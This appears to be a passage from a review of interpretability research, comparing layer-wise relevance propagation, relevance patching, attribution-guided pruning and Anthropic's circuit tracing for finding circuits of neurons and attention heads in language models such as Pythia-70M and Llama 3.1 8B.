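Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits that match verbs to their subjects in Pythia-70M, a very small model. They used 300 sentences to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. Circuits found with relevance patching were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each estimate. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. But performance collapsed when the researchers removed the error terms in the residual stream, so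 the features they could interpret were not enough on their own.

In the same model, about 1,500 neurons accounted for just half of the performance. That seemed to support a common belief that single neurons make poor building blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford and the research organization Transluce, challenges this belief. They developed relevance patching at the same time as the Berlin-led team, but used that team's name for the method.

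They argue that earlier comparisons treated the wrong values as "neurons". A feed-forward layer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce its output, and earlier work used the entries of that output. On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs.

Replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching closed the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on the verb task. But relevance patching brought no improvement for features in the residual stream. All these measurements used the original model, with its normal nonlinear layers, so the results don't depend on LRP's approximations being right.

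They also tried finding circuits without a second prompt, by setting n′ to zero. The score then has the same size as the neuron's ordinary LRP relevance, a × c. It again beat integrated gradients, which is direct evidence that LRP can rank a language model's internal parts as well as its input words.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues then repeated an Anthropic study on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model may answer this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin.

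Relevance patching selected 257 neurons for this question. From these, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups matched those Anthropic had found in a different model by using learned features instead of neurons. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's first choice.

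In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is better evidence than the earlier candy-store demonstration with AttnLRP because the test changes only one neuron and covers many prompts. The 23 neurons are less convincing as a complete account of the answer, since people chose them for their descriptions. The researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand.

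They acknowledge that a thorough circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A follow-up paper, *ADAG*, presents an automated way to group and describe these neurons.

### Removing what is irrelevant, or harmful

At Fraunhofer HHI, LRP's developers approached circuits through pruning. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, applied one procedure to three problems in Llama and OPT models:

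1. Choose a set of reference texts.
2. Use LRP to calculate the relevance of each component on each text. A component can be a neuron, an attention head or a single weight.
3. Average the relevance over the texts.
4. Set the components with the lowest averages to zero.

The procedure's effect depends on the texts used. With varied texts from Wikipedia or the web, the goal is a smaller model that keeps its general ability. With prompts for one task, such as indirect object identification, the procedure removes the parts of the model that the task doesn't require. The researchers keep pruning as long as performance on the task stays above a chosen threshold, and the remaining parts form the circuit.

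Correcting a model involves running the procedure separately on harmful and general texts and comparing the results. Suppose one weight has an average relevance of 0.8 on toxic texts and 0.7 on general ones, while another has 0.5 and 0.1. The first is more relevant to toxic output, but removing it would probably damage the model's other abilities. The second is the better one to remove because the difference between its two scores is larger (0.4, compared with 0.1 for the first).

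Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues report that pruning with LRP can make models much smaller with little loss of performance. This pruning requires no fine-tuning, an advantage over most versions of ClArC. But removing scattered single weights saves less in practice than you would expect from the number of zeros, because current hardware handles scattered zeros poorly.

The circuits also differ from those of relevance patching, which scores activations at particular positions in particular prompts. Pruning selects parts of the model itself, so the same circuit applies to any input. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues consider this easier to interpret and more useful for correcting a model. However, a weight that looks irrelevant on every reference text may still matter for a rare input. Pruning image classifiers before anyone has found a spurious cue carries the same risk.

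### The same frozen attention at Anthropic

Anthropic's circuit tracing contains a step that closely resembles CP-LRP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains single answers with attribution graphs, whose nodes are input tokens, internal features and output logits. The method replaces the feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate those layers using sparse features. For the prompt under study, it also adds the transcoder's errors back so that the outputs match the original model's exactly.

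They then hold the attention weights and the normalization denominators constant. With these frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum, and the connection from feature s to feature t has the strength

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the slope of t's input with respect to it. The strengths of all connections into t add up to t's input. In LRP terms, aₛwₛₜ is the message that LRP-0 would send from t to s if t's relevance equalled its input. The property that makes the graph readable is a local form of conservation.

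The methods use this step differently. CP-LRP passes relevance through the original feed-forward layers and sums it over all paths to give a total for each word or neuron. Circuit tracing stops at each feature and records the direct connections between features, so a reader can follow the intermediate computation.

Anthropic probably didn't take the idea of freezing attention patterns from the Berlin group. Ameisen and colleagues call it a standard approach and trace it to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published in 2021. CP-LRP appeared in 2022, so it can't have been the source. The dates are weaker evidence about the normalization denominators, and independent discovery is unproven there.

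By 2026, researchers outside both groups treated relevance propagation and circuit analysis as versions of one idea. Arora and colleagues cite CP-LRP and circuit tracing together as methods that replace a model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that fit a specific input. Their own rules also freeze the attention weights, which the Berlin-led experiments on relevance patching had not done.

Circuit tracing and CP-LRP also both leave out how words affect where the model attends. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows how "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute a letter, but it gives "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends.

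### Bringing the attention scores back in

AttnLRP is one way to include such influences. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, a South Korean team (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax to score components. Their method starts from the direction that raises the chosen token's logit and passes it backward through the model. They also list relevance patching among existing methods for finding circuits.

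Their method has adjustable weights for the paths through an attention head. The default split is the same as in AttnLRP, with half going to the values, a quarter each to the queries and keys, and equal shares in gated layers. The experiments compare the method with attribution patching and many others, but not with AttnLRP or relevance patching, so they don't show how much of it is new in practice.

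Jantsch and colleagues used relevance propagation to score all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 prompts for indirect object identification, and compared the scores with those from activation patching. The correlation was 0.80, and the two methods agreed on 14 of the top 20 heads. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect.

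They also varied the balance between content (the values and the signal in gated layers) and control (the queries, keys and gates). Putting 50 to 70 percent of the weight on content worked best for input words, but the best share for internal components was only about 20 percent. The second result suggests that freezing attention may discard much of the information needed to find circuits. They still recommend an equal balance for general use, based on further tests on other kinds of task.

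### Joint projects more than a merger

The best-documented personal link between the two communities is the paper on relevance patching, which combined people, funding and methods from both. Rezaei Jafari was partly supported by the MATS training programme and completed the foundational experiments there. The German research ministry also funded the work through BIFOLD. Nanda was a co-author, and the new method improves on his own estimate.

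There are few other examples of this kind. The pruning study came from researchers at Fraunhofer HHI and partner institutes, who took up circuits as a new use for LRP. Arora and colleagues came to relevance patching from circuit analysis, without a Berlin co-author. Their work is arguably a stronger sign of LRP's influence than a joint paper would be, because they had no stake in its reputation and report that it did best among the attribution methods they compared on a standard benchmark for finding circuits.

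Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind worked together to reproduce and extend circuit tracing, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. This was the largest joint effort on attribution graphs, and it did not include the Berlin group.

Barez and colleagues see a broader convergence, with scattered communities increasingly adopting the name "mechanistic interpretability". Their survey still discusses input attribution and mechanistic methods in separate sections. LRP now belongs in both categories, since the same backward pass can score a word in the prompt or a neuron in a hidden layer.
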